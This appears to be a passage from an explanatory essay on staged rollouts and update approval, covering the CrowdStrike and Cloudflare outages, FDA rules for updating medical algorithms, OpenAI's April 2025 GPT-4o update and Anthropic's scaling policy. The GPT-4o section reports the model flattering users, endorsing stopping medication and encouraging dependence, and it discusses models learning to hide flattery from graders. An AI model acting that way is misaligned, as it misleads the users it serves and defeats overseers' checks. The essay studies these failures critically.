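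Tests and experience had given CrowdStrike false confidence. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company relied on a stress test in March, on the validator, and on four earlier files of the same kind that had worked on customers' computers. None of those files used the 21st field. More files like them would have been equally poor evidence, because they couldn't have triggered the fault.

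CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then it had affected about 8.5 million Windows devices, according to an early estimate in Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). This was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Grill CrowdStrike on IT Outage and Cybersecurity Gaps* reports 3,000 cancelled and 11,800 delayed flights, along with cancelled surgeries and disruption at emergency call centres.

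Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it, but it didn't repair those that had crashed. Technicians at first had to fix these by hand, and CrowdStrike didn't introduce automated repairs until 22 July. About 99% of sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the outage began. Canary calculations include only the harm that occurs before a release is rolled back, so an error budget based on a 78-minute fault would have badly underestimated the damage.

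A canary release would very probably have caught this fault. The sensor crashed the next time Windows sent it a certain kind of routine message, so engineers would have seen the problem quickly on a small number of machines. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to a random 1% of the 8.5 million devices, about 85,000 would have crashed. A trial on the company's own computers might have spared customers entirely.

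CrowdStrike had a reason to move quickly, since delaying a security update gives attackers more time. But the July update was meant to collect information about possible new attack techniques, so waiting an hour would probably have done little harm. The company had exempted a whole class of changes from staged release, regardless of urgency. It also treated the files in these updates as data rather than code, although both could crash a computer.

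### CrowdStrike's reforms

CrowdStrike fixed the immediate fault in several places. By 27 July, it had added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of the list, and another that confirms the number of fields matches when engineers build the sensor. It also began testing every field with something other than a wildcard. These changes prevent the same error from recurring, but staged release is the reform most likely to limit the damage from a different one.

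Under the new system, CrowdStrike tests each content file on a canary group and then releases it to successively larger rings of customers. It collects data at each ring before moving to the next and withdraws the file if problems appear. In September 2024, Meyers confirmed that content now went out this way (*Testimony of Adam Meyers*). He also said "we are now treating the content updates as code" (quoted in CRN's *CrowdStrike Exec*).

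Customers can now also choose whether to take content updates early, at general release, or later. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress, shares updates* reports Meyers's warning that those who wait will lack the latest information about threats. Customers who update early get faster protection and act as a canary for everyone else.

By July 2025, customers could also keep their computers on a particular content version and set separate update schedules for test machines, workstations and critical systems, according to CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025). The sensor can now detect repeated crashes and automatically put the computer into a safe mode. This addresses the slow recovery of 2024, which staged release alone would not have shortened for the first machines to crash.

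### The same gap at Cloudflare

Some companies still had similar gaps after CrowdStrike's outage. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, had two global outages in late 2025, both caused by configuration changes that reached its network without a gradual rollout. The second, on 5 December, began with an urgent effort to protect customers from a serious flaw in the React web software. Cloudflare was increasing a memory limit through its gradual rollout system when engineers noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the new limit. They turned the tool off through a separate system that sent changes out without staging. TechInformed reported that the resulting outage lasted 25 minutes and affected about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare served.

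The engineers had released the change they thought was risky in stages, but rushed out the one that seemed trivial. An AI lab could make the same mistake if it gave a new checkpoint to 1% of users but changed its instructions, tools or monitoring for everyone at once.

By May 2026, Cloudflare had built Snapstone, a system that releases configuration changes gradually, monitors their effects and reverses them automatically if something goes wrong. Teams can bring other types of configuration under Snapstone when they find them to be dangerous. The company says that "in most cases" its configuration changes no longer reach the network instantly, which implies that some still do.

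Cloudflare also changed how its programs handle a bad configuration file. If a program can't read a new configuration, it should keep using the last one that worked. If it has none, it either lets traffic through with reduced functions or blocks it, whichever is safer for that product. A canary only limits how many users receive a faulty change, while these fallbacks protect even the first users who receive it.

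Cloudflare now releases changes to Workers, its service for running customers' programs, to free customers first. It deployed new versions more than 50 times in one week in 2026. Starting with free customers protects paying customers, but it weakens the evidence if free customers use the service differently. A fault in a feature that only large companies use would not appear until the change reached them.

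The reforms also caused another outage on 20 February 2026, when Cloudflare was trying to replace a risky manual procedure with an automated one. The change was to a service that lets customers use their own internet addresses, and Cloudflare traced the failure to the new code that was supposed to remove addresses automatically.

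## Approving successive versions of a medical algorithm

Engineers who run a canary release compare each new version with the one it would replace. If they accept every version that is only slightly worse, the losses add up. With a margin of 5 percentage points, they could accept ten versions in a row that are each 2 points less accurate than the one before, and accuracy would fall by 20 points. Statisticians call this decline bio-creep. The term comes from drug trials in which researchers show that a new drug is not much worse than the current one, which may itself have been approved in the same way.

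Companies that sell medical software based on machine learning can also run into bio-creep. The FDA used to approve only "locked" algorithms, which stay the same after approval. But machine learning programs can improve as they learn from more patients, and a company can update software much more easily than a drug. In 2019 the FDA proposed letting companies make updates under a procedure agreed in advance, but didn't say how that procedure should decide which updates to approve. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) compares several possible procedures. It treats the stream of updates as a series of statistical tests, each of which can wrongly let through a worse program.

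### What counts as an acceptable update

For a program that detects a disease, the usual measures are sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom it flags, and specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it clears. Feng and colleagues call an update acceptable if no measure is worse than the comparison version's by more than the non-inferiority margin and at least one is better.

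One example is ContaCT, which looks for blocked arteries in brain scans and alerts a specialist. Its sensitivity was 87% and its specificity was 89%. With a 5-point margin, an update with 84% sensitivity and 92% specificity would be acceptable. An update with 81% and 95% would not, because it loses 6 points of sensitivity, and neither would one with 86% and 88%, because it improves neither measure. The margins can differ between measures. A regulator might want a small one for ContaCT's sensitivity, since each point lost means missing one more of every 100 blockages.

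Requiring an improvement on one measure doesn't prevent bio-creep. Suppose each update lowers one measure by 2.5 points and raises the other by 1.25, alternating which one it lowers. Each update is acceptable compared with the version before it. But after two updates, both measures are 1.25 points lower than at the start, and each further pair of updates lowers them again.

A company could make such updates with good intentions, for example by simplifying a program so that it needs fewer measurements from each patient. It could also repeatedly overfit its program to the training data. Feng and colleagues also point to less innocent motives, noting that drug companies have changed products mainly to extend patents, hinder competitors or sell something as new.

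### Choosing the comparison

The simplest cautious policy is to test each update against the latest approved version, but this allows bio-creep, in which small losses accumulate over successive updates. Testing only against the first version prevents performance from gradually falling far below the original standard. A company might defend this policy by pointing out that the law only required the first version to be better than having no such software. But the policy lets the company discard later improvements. If the first version had a sensitivity and specificity of 70% and the current one has 80% for both, an update with 75% for both would pass.

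A company that tests each update only against the latest version can lose up to one margin of performance each time. Feng and colleagues therefore also study policies that test an update against every version approved so far. Under these policies, apart from statistical errors, an approved update is at most one margin below the best earlier version on any measure.

The company makes these comparisons in order, from the oldest version to the newest, and stops at the first failure. This method, called gate-keeping, lets the company run every comparison at the full error level. If an update is unacceptable compared with some earlier version, it can be approved only if it wrongly passes the first comparison it should fail. With a test at the 1% level, that happens at most 1% of the time, however many comparisons follow.

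The tests use only data from patients seen after the company proposed the update, so the company can't have tuned the program to that data. If the evidence is unclear, the company can use a sequential test to check again as more data arrives, up to a deadline.

### An error budget

Even with the right comparisons, a company that tests enough bad updates will eventually approve one by chance. Feng and colleagues' policy, called BAC for "bad approval count", limits this risk by capping the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window of time. An approval counts as bad if the update is unacceptable compared with any version approved earlier.

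Suppose a company proposes one update a month, and the budget is 0.2 bad approvals in any 15 months. If all 15 updates were bad and the company tested each at the usual 5% level, it could expect up to 15 × 0.05 = 0.75 bad approvals. To stay within the budget, it could test each update at 0.2 ÷ 15, or about 1.3%. This stricter level requires about 43% more data for each comparison, according to the sample-size formula for canaries in the previous section.

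The company could instead test four updates at 5% and use up the whole budget. It could then not test another until the first of those tests dropped out of the window. If the window never ended, the company would never recover any of its budget, and approvals would eventually become almost impossible. But with a limited window, errors can build up over the years. A budget of 0.2 per 15 months allows about two bad approvals on average over 150 months.

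A second policy, BABR ("bad approval and benchmark ratios"), lets the company earn more budget by proving that its software has improved. The first version is the initial benchmark. A later version becomes the new benchmark if the company shows that it is better than the last one, with no allowance for losses. The budget is then

0.2 × (1 + number of new benchmarks in the window)

If one of the four updates in the example became a benchmark, the budget would rise from 0.2 to 0.4, and the company could test four more at 5%. The company can't raise the budget by alternating between two equally good versions, because neither would be a proven improvement. A separate budget limits false benchmarks. BABR suits a regulator who wants the software to improve on average and can tolerate an occasional drop.

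### Simulated results

Feng and colleagues simulated each policy 50 times in several situations, with a 5-point margin, a budget of 0.2 and a window of 15 periods. In the first situation, each proposed update was slightly worse overall than the version in use, following the alternating pattern described above. In the second, the proposed updates improved for 15 periods, then alternated between ten periods of decline and ten of improvement. In the third, the company retrained its program on a growing set of data. In the fourth, each update was 4 points better on both measures than the version in use. The table gives sensitivity at the end of the run for the first two situations and averaged over the run for the other two.

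| Policy | Slow decline (final) | Rise and fall (final) | More data (average) | Large gains (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first version | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% | 68.2% |
| Approve everything | not reported | 71.1% | 92.2% | 79.0% |
| Test against the latest version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% | 77.1% |
| Test against the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% | 77.9% |
| BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% | 75.3% |
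| BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% | 75.7% |

In the slow decline, companies that tested only against the latest version approved about nine updates on average and lost 7 points each of sensitivity and specificity. Companies under the two budget policies approved about one update and lost about 1 point. Neither budget policy led to a bad approval in any of the 50 runs, although by the rule of three the true share of runs with a bad approval could be as high as 6%.

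Testing only against the first version worked well when the updates slowly declined in quality, because the first version was also the best. It failed when the updates rose and fell in quality, because the first version became a low standard. Companies then approved about 42 updates, many of them worse than the software they replaced.

The budget policies were slower to approve good updates. When every update was a large improvement, they gave an average sensitivity 1.4 to 1.8 points lower than testing against the latest version, and 3.3 to 3.7 points lower than approving everything. The final versions were almost equally good, so the loss in sensitivity affected patients who came before the better software was approved. BABR was only slightly faster than BAC, and in the third situation it had no advantage because companies rarely proved an improvement large enough to earn more budget.

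Testing against the latest version did at least as well as the budget policies in three of these four situations. The case for a budget therefore depends mainly on the slow decline, which Feng and colleagues designed to produce bio-creep. A budget causes a small loss when a company's updates are mostly good, but it prevents a large one when many are slightly bad. A regulator that can't tell in advance which kind of company it is dealing with has good reason to require a budget.

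### When patients change

The error budgets assume that the patients and the data stay roughly the same. In a fifth simulation, the accuracy of each version rose and fell over time, and every proposed update was worse on average than the version in use. When all versions rose and fell together, BAC still kept errors within its budget. When different versions were better at different times, bad updates looked good for a while and were approved. Average sensitivity was 68.7% under BAC, compared with 71.2% for companies that kept the first version.

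Keeping the first version isn't necessarily safe either, because it may become less accurate as patients and medical practice change. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) addresses this problem by allowing the software to abstain, so that a hospital can refer the patient to a human expert or order another test. The penalty for abstaining is fixed in advance.

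Feng's method, learning-to-approve, runs several approval policies side by side and gives each a weight. One policy always abstains. After each period, the method multiplies each policy's weight by e^(−λ × loss), where the loss measures how bad the policy's predictions were and λ sets how fast the weights change. Suppose two policies start with equal weights and λ is 1.6, about the value in Feng's simulations. After five periods, a policy with a loss of 0.3 in each period would have a fifth of the weight of one with a loss of 0.1. The software's predictions and its rate of abstaining depend on these weights.

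If conditions change by only a limited amount in each period, the method can keep the average loss below the penalty for abstaining plus a margin. Feng set that margin at 60% of the penalty in the simulations, which made the guarantee fairly loose, but the results were better than guaranteed. Repeated statistical tests did well when the data were stable and badly when the data changed after each approval, while a method designed for hostile changes did the reverse. Learning-to-approve with 12 candidate policies matched or beat the best fixed policy in all four situations tested.

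Feng also used records of more than 40,000 intensive-care patients from 2009 to 2019 to simulate a program that predicted deaths in hospital. The average loss of a locked program rose from 0.08 to 0.10 over the decade. Approving every quarterly update gave the lowest average loss, 0.075, while repeated tests and learning-to-approve both gave about 0.08. In a second experiment, programs predicted the star ratings of Yelp reviews from their text. The average error of a locked program grew from 0.85 to 1.15 stars in about ten years. Repeated tests did best, and learning-to-approve came close.

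In both experiments, a simpler policy did slightly better than Feng's learning-to-approve method, but it was a different policy each time. The method's advantage is that nobody has to choose the right policy beforehand. It requires a safe way for the software to abstain, and enough experts to handle the cases where it does.

Both studies also assume that the company soon learns the correct answer for a representative sample of patients, which can be difficult. In the 2019 paper, Feng and colleagues mention a blood test for cancer whose trial checks whether patients are diagnosed within 30 months, by which time the company may have several newer versions. The test result may also change what doctors do and so affect who is diagnosed. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts review the software thoroughly every couple of years and that companies use automatic approval rules only between these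 reviews.

### Predetermined change control plans

US law now allows a medical device company to get approval for future changes along with the device itself. The company submits a predetermined change control plan and can later make the changes it describes without a new application. FDA staff explained in a webinar that the law covers all types of device. The agency's advice for AI devices is in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The current edition, issued in August 2025, still calls for a plan with three parts: the planned changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the current edition also includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs a new application.

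The FDA's 2024 guidance recommends that a company plan only a few specific changes, each of which it can test. The company might plan to retrain its program on new data, accept images from another make of scanner, or improve results for a group of patients already covered by the approval. The device must keep its intended use. Updates may be automatic, though the FDA suggests that companies set clear limits on them.

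One of the FDA's examples closely matches Feng and colleagues' definition of an acceptable update. A company wants to retrain a program that warns of dangerous changes in intensive-care patients. The new version must give significantly fewer false alarms, and its sensitivity must stay within a set margin of the original's. In one scenario, it meets both conditions and the company can release it. In another, the company finds that the retrained program can predict these changes before they begin. The company must submit a new application to the FDA before advertising this ability, because the plan didn't include it or any way to test it.

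The FDA recommends comparing each update with both the original version and the latest one. This combines the two simple policies that Feng and colleagues tested, and it would catch the slow decline in their first simulation. But it could miss a decline that follows an improvement. Suppose a program's sensitivity and specificity both rise from 70% to 80%, then fall over a series of updates that each lower one measure by 2.5 points and raise the other by 1.25. Each update would be acceptable compared with the latest version, and none would fail the comparison with the original until both measures were back near 70%.

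A company could close this gap by including every approved version in its plan. One question the FDA suggests is how the company will compare an update with "previously validated versions, including the original version". But the guidance sets no overall error budget for a series of updates, and each plan has its own tests and pass marks.

If an update fails, the company must record the failure and not release the update. It may test again if the cause turns out to have nothing to do with the plan. Retesting is reasonable after a scanner breaks, for example, but a company that looks harder for unrelated causes after failures than after successes will approve too many bad updates. Releasing a significant change outside the plan generally makes the device illegal to sell, and the FDA can seize the device or seek a court order.

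A separate rule limits bio-creep between devices. Many companies get clearance by showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a change plan, the company must compare the new device with the version from before any changes under that plan. An updated version can serve as the comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a new application. This stops companies from chaining comparisons through versions that the agency never reviewed.

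The guidance is less definite about what happens after release. Under it, companies should monitor safety and performance, but it includes only a question about whether they will have criteria or a plan for returning to an earlier version.

### Evidence from use

The FDA had authorised more than 1,247 AI devices by mid-2025, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found change plans documented for only a minority of the devices authorised in 2024.

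Fibresolve, one of the devices with a plan, examines chest scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung-scarring disease with no known cause. The first version used only the scans, and the second also uses age, sex and a measure of lung capacity. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The team included staff of IMVARIA, which makes Fibresolve.

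| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The plan's margin of 10 points is generous for a program with a sensitivity of 41%, because a 10-point loss would mean missing about a quarter of the cases that the first version found. Version 2 would have passed with a margin of only 2 points. But it gave only three more correct answers among patients with the disease and three more among those without it, an improvement that chance could explain. Lung capacity data were missing for 29 of the 300 patients, so version 2 used the version 1 program for them, and their results could not differ.

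The company had already used these 300 patients to test version 1. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues argue that reusing them is much more efficient than running a new clinical study for every update, and the diagnoses were unusually reliable, since 94.7% of the patients had had tissue examined after surgery. Reusing the patients is a sensible trade-off for a single update. But if the company tests many versions on them, it may gradually select versions that happen to suit those 300 people. Feng and colleagues' error budgets avoid this by requiring new patients for every test. The FDA allows reuse but asks companies how they will keep developers from learning too much about the test data.

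## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An error budget limits how often a bad update passes a test by luck, but it doesn't help if the fault itself improves the test score. In April 2025 OpenAI promoted a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, largely because users in a trial liked it. Within days the company withdrew it because it flattered users excessively. Researchers call this fault sycophancy, which means agreeing with users or praising them whether or not they deserve it.

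### What changed in training

OpenAI updates models like GPT-4o partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of the model's memory of past conversations, and a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

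The company called this an early assessment, but its staff apparently reached much the same view. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that teams who examined the update found that training had given too much weight to conversations users liked.

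### The evidence before launch

Engineers had built many candidates and kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. They then ran an A/B test, in which some users receive a new version and the company compares their behaviour with everyone else's. Users preferred the answers from one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

| Check | What it covered | Result for HH |
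|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat quality and personality, on prepared questions | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly misuse by malicious users, plus questions on topics such as suicide and health | Among the best candidates |
| A/B test | Thumbs up or down, side-by-side preferences, patterns of use | Users liked it |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model came across in conversation | "Slightly off" |
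| Sycophancy evaluation | Nothing, because the launch process had none | None |

The last row is hard to excuse because OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already included a rule against sycophancy, and Anthropic, a competitor, had built a test for it in 2022.

Only the expert testers in this process objected, and OpenAI overruled them. OpenAI wrote that some of them worried about the model's tone and style but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. However, a member of the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had found HH too eager to prolong conversations and validate users, and three employees said the team had opened a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. If these employees are right, OpenAI had been warned specifically about sycophancy. Either way, OpenAI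 launched the update because of what it called "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model".

Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post with the same title as OpenAI's, considers this the biggest mistake, though that is easier to say in hindsight. A lab can't judge how much weight to give its experts' unease without knowing how often they object to good updates, and OpenAI gave no such figure. Suppose one update in ten is bad, and testers object to 80% of the bad ones and 20% of the good ones. An update they object to then has a 31% chance of being bad (0.08 ÷ 0.26). That may be too low to justify abandoning the update, but it easily justifies a week's delay to turn the complaint into a test.

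### Rollout and rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Complaints began immediately. By Saturday, The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) was quoting chief executive Sam Altman's admission that the model "glazes too much", slang for excessive flattery. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects reports of ChatGPT praising an absurd business idea and endorsing a user's decision to stop taking medication.

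Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. The change quickly softened the behaviour. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first and shorter account, says that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The update went from a small test to all users in about a day, without the intermediate stages of a canary release. If OpenAI had held it at 5% of users until Sunday, at most about 25 million people would have been exposed to it. Users would probably still have complained publicly, since a group that large would include many people who post screenshots.

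### A test that rewarded the harm

A bigger A/B test would have made things worse. Suppose a lab promotes a candidate when users prefer its answers to the incumbent's significantly more than half the time, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. If users prefer the candidate in a share p of n comparisons, the chance of promotion is approximately

Φ[(p − 0.5) × √n ÷ 0.5 − 1.645]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table compares two harmful candidates. Users dislike the harm that the first one does, so they prefer it in only 48% of comparisons. The second flatters them, and they prefer it in 52%.

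| Comparisons | Chance of promotion if harm lowers approval (48%) | Chance of promotion if harm raises approval (52%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 35% |
| 10,000 | practically nil | 99% |

With more data, the lab is less likely to promote the first candidate but almost certain to promote the second. The 3+3 rule, BOIN and Netflix's sequential test can all err when they have too little data, but they count events that everyone agrees are bad. OpenAI's mistake was choosing the wrong endpoint (the outcome that a trial uses to judge success).

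There is now experimental evidence that flattery raises approval while doing harm. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them. Those who got the endorsing model were 25% more convinced that they were in the right, 10% less willing to apologise or make amends, and 13% more likely to say they would use the model again. Across the experiments, people rated the sycophantic answers 9% to 15% higher in quality.

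Many participants described the flattering model as objective or fair, so asking users whether a model is sycophantic may not help much. The study's main weakness is that it had no neutral version, so some of the gap in ratings may come from people's dislike of being told off. It also measured what people said they would do after one conversation, rather than what they did over months.

A longer A/B test might have helped if users had grown tired of the praise. In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. But the A/B test already measured whether users came back each day, and a model that makes people dependent on it will do well on that measure for as long as the test runs. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, including a month-long study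 of 981 people, in which the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappy people may use ChatGPT more, so this doesn't prove that use caused the harm, but it does make heavy use a poor sign of benefit.

Two features of the process made the problem worse. OpenAI had trained the candidate on thumbs-up data and then used thumbs-up data to help judge it, so the test was not independent of the training. OpenAI also picked the most popular of several candidates, which tends to select the most flattering one if flattery explains part of the difference in popularity.

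The A/B test had almost certainly already produced the evidence, in conversations that nobody scored for sycophancy. The sample was large enough. If sycophantic answers had risen from 5% to 10%, about 470 graded answers from each version would have been enough to detect the change, according to the sample-size formula for canaries. The flattery itself, at least, could also have been detected quickly, since people noticed it in single replies.

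### What OpenAI promised

In its longer account, OpenAI said it would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and A/B test results looked good. It would give hands-on testing more weight and add sycophancy evaluations to the launch process. In some cases, it would run an "alpha" phase in which volunteers try a model before release. It would also announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

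By August 2025, OpenAI had sycophancy evaluations in place. Its *GPT-5 System Card*, published that month, gives GPT-4o a score of 0.145 and its replacement, gpt-5-main, a score of 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common with gpt-5-main for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

These are large improvements, but OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the training and test scores are similar, the model may have learned to avoid only what the grader detects. *GPT-5s Are Alive* objects that training against one visible fault teaches a model to hide it better, though it accepts that subtler flattery is an improvement in the short run. The figures from real traffic would have the same problem if OpenAI used the same grader there.

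Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that psychiatrists at Stanford University and the non-profit Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but still poor at detecting harmful patterns across a long conversation. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to the GPT-5 system card* reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had cut the share of unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) cites legal filings in which a family suing OpenAI calls the tests in the GPT-5 card inadequate.

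Evidence on the other promises is less complete. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in June 2025 the company withdrew a version of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. This shows that detection was faster, but it still happened after release.

A voice update in June 2025 came with a list of known limitations, as promised. The notes for changes to ChatGPT's tone and style in February, March and May 2026 describe improvements but no limitations. As for the alpha phase, TestingCatalog's *OpenAI tests ChatGPT agent upgrades powered by new alpha models* (2025) reported "alpha models" in ChatGPT in September 2025, but they seem to have appeared by mistake and soon disappeared. Georgetown Law complained in July 2025 that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged independent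 verification. The complaint is still fair when applied to OpenAI's decisions, because outsiders can't see how much weight OpenAI now gives an expert's objection.

The most substantial change came with OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), which describes a method that takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has the candidate model write a new one. Graders then check the new replies for misbehaviour. This addresses the endpoint problem directly because it measures what the model does, regardless of whether the user would have liked it.

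In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested the method on four releases. Where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 comparable cases, against 7 of 13 for the older tests. It was less impressive when rates changed little. For one release, it was more accurate in only 11 of 20 categories than a simple guess that rates would stay the same. Its worst forecast for that release was too low by a factor of 21.

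The simulation also can't measure faults rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A fault at that rate would occur about 2,500 times in every 500 million messages. Because the simulation generates only one reply per conversation, it can't show how weeks of agreement from the model affect a user.

Commercial pressure remains. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and a memo linked to the message included a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. HH had performed better on daily return, among other measures.

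### Did the rollback show that the system worked?

OpenAI found the fault within three days and removed it within five. No laboratory test covers everything hundreds of millions of people will do. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) argues that some failures will inevitably appear only in real use. On this view, a company should expect some bad launches and judge itself on how quickly it reverses them. Willison compared OpenAI's longer account to a good report on a service outage.

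This defence works better for unforeseen problems than for sycophancy, a risk that OpenAI had discussed internally and written into its Model Spec. It also assumes that the rollback restored a safe version, but that version, a late-March update known internally as GG, was itself sycophantic. Altman said that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too flattering, but GG was better at maths, science and coding than its predecessors, and OpenAI didn't want to lose those gains. GG remained the version that HH was compared with, and it replaced HH in the rollback. This resembles bio-creep, with the added difficulty that approval rose as the model got worse. GPT-4o stayed the default until GPT-5 replaced it in August.

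Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. HH was in use for only a few days, so it can't explain most of a problem that lasted through the spring and summer. Altman had begun receiving emails in March from people who believed ChatGPT was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them. Adam Raine, a California teenager whose parents later sued OpenAI, began discussing suicide with ChatGPT that month and died in April.

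These cases don't establish how many crises the chatbot caused. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so some would have become ill while using it whatever it told them. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but that figure doesn't separate people the chatbot made worse from those who were already ill. OpenAI could not have made even this estimate in the spring, because it was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress. It therefore missed any harm the more popular version was doing, although its monitoring had caught the version that annoyed people.

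## Anthropic's scaling policy and the Claude Mythos Preview review

OpenAI's launch process for GPT-4o had no rule requiring a delay when testers were uneasy about the model. Anthropic has had written rules for delaying a model since September 2023, but its Responsible Scaling Policy covers catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. As Anthropic's models become more capable, the company must reassess them and, past certain capability thresholds, protect them better.

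Anthropic rewrote the policy in October 2024 and February 2026, and has made smaller revisions in between and since. The table compares three versions.

| Version | What triggers a new review | What Anthropic must do if safeguards lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | A fourfold rise in effective compute, or three months | Pause training |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | A fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of improvements after training | Use interim safeguards or, failing that, withdraw the model or delete its weights; train nothing as capable until security is adequate |
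| 3.4 (July 2026) | Three to six months, a significantly more capable public model, or a significantly riskier internal one | Explain publicly why the benefits justify the risk; delay only in certain competitive situations |

### The fourfold step

Effective compute is the computation used to train a model, adjusted for better methods. Suppose a lab trains a model with twice the computation of the last one it tested, and better methods make each unit twice as productive. Effective compute has then risen fourfold, and the lab has to run the tests again.

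In the first version, Anthropic (2023) combined this step with a safety buffer. It aimed for tests that would give a warning at a sixth of the effective compute at which a model became dangerous. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 units, so the warning comes at 100. In the worst case, Anthropic tests the model at 99 units, sees no warning, and doesn't test again until 396 units. The second test gives a warning with 204 units left, so if training adds 10 units a day, the company has about 20 days to study the results. But if the true buffer were only threefold, the model would become dangerous at 300 units and would be about a third past that point by the second test.

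Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. After a warning, the company could continue training if the next level's safeguards were ready to switch on. Otherwise, it had to pause and find out whether the test had been too cautious. If so, it could write a new test and resume once the board approved the change. If the model really was close to the danger level, training had to wait for the safeguards. If the model was already past that level, the company would lock down its weights and consider deleting them.

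Letting a company write a new test carries the same risk as reclassifying the side effect did in the rViscumin trial. Tests are sometimes wrong, but a company that has just paused an expensive training run has a strong motive to find fault with the test.

Looking back on the policy's first year, Anthropic acknowledged that it hadn't designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold buffer, and that it couldn't confidently predict one with its techniques. Some tests also left out basic ways of getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step, which could have made a model look weaker than it was.

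The second version dropped the fixed buffer. It also doubled the time limit to six months, because the shorter limit had led teams to test often at the expense of testing well. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) measured growth from the last model that had gone through the full tests, so small steps added up. Three successive models that each raised effective compute by 60% would together pass the fourfold threshold (1.6³ = 4.1). Measuring from the last fully tested model prevented the bio-creep that can occur when each version is compared only with the one before it.

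The second version also changed the burden of proof. Anthropic had to show that a model was far enough below each threshold, or else treat the model as having crossed it. Such a rule leads to more false holds but fewer false promotions. The drawback of a false hold was modest here, since it usually meant adding safeguards rather than cancelling the model.

How often the fourfold step would apply depends on the pace of progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example in which effective compute grows ninefold in a year, threefold from more computation and threefold from better methods. At that rate a fourfold rise takes about seven and a half months, so the six-month limit would come first, after a threefold rise. If progress were twice as fast, with effective compute growing 81-fold in a year, the fourfold step would arrive in less than four months.

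### Reports in place of steps

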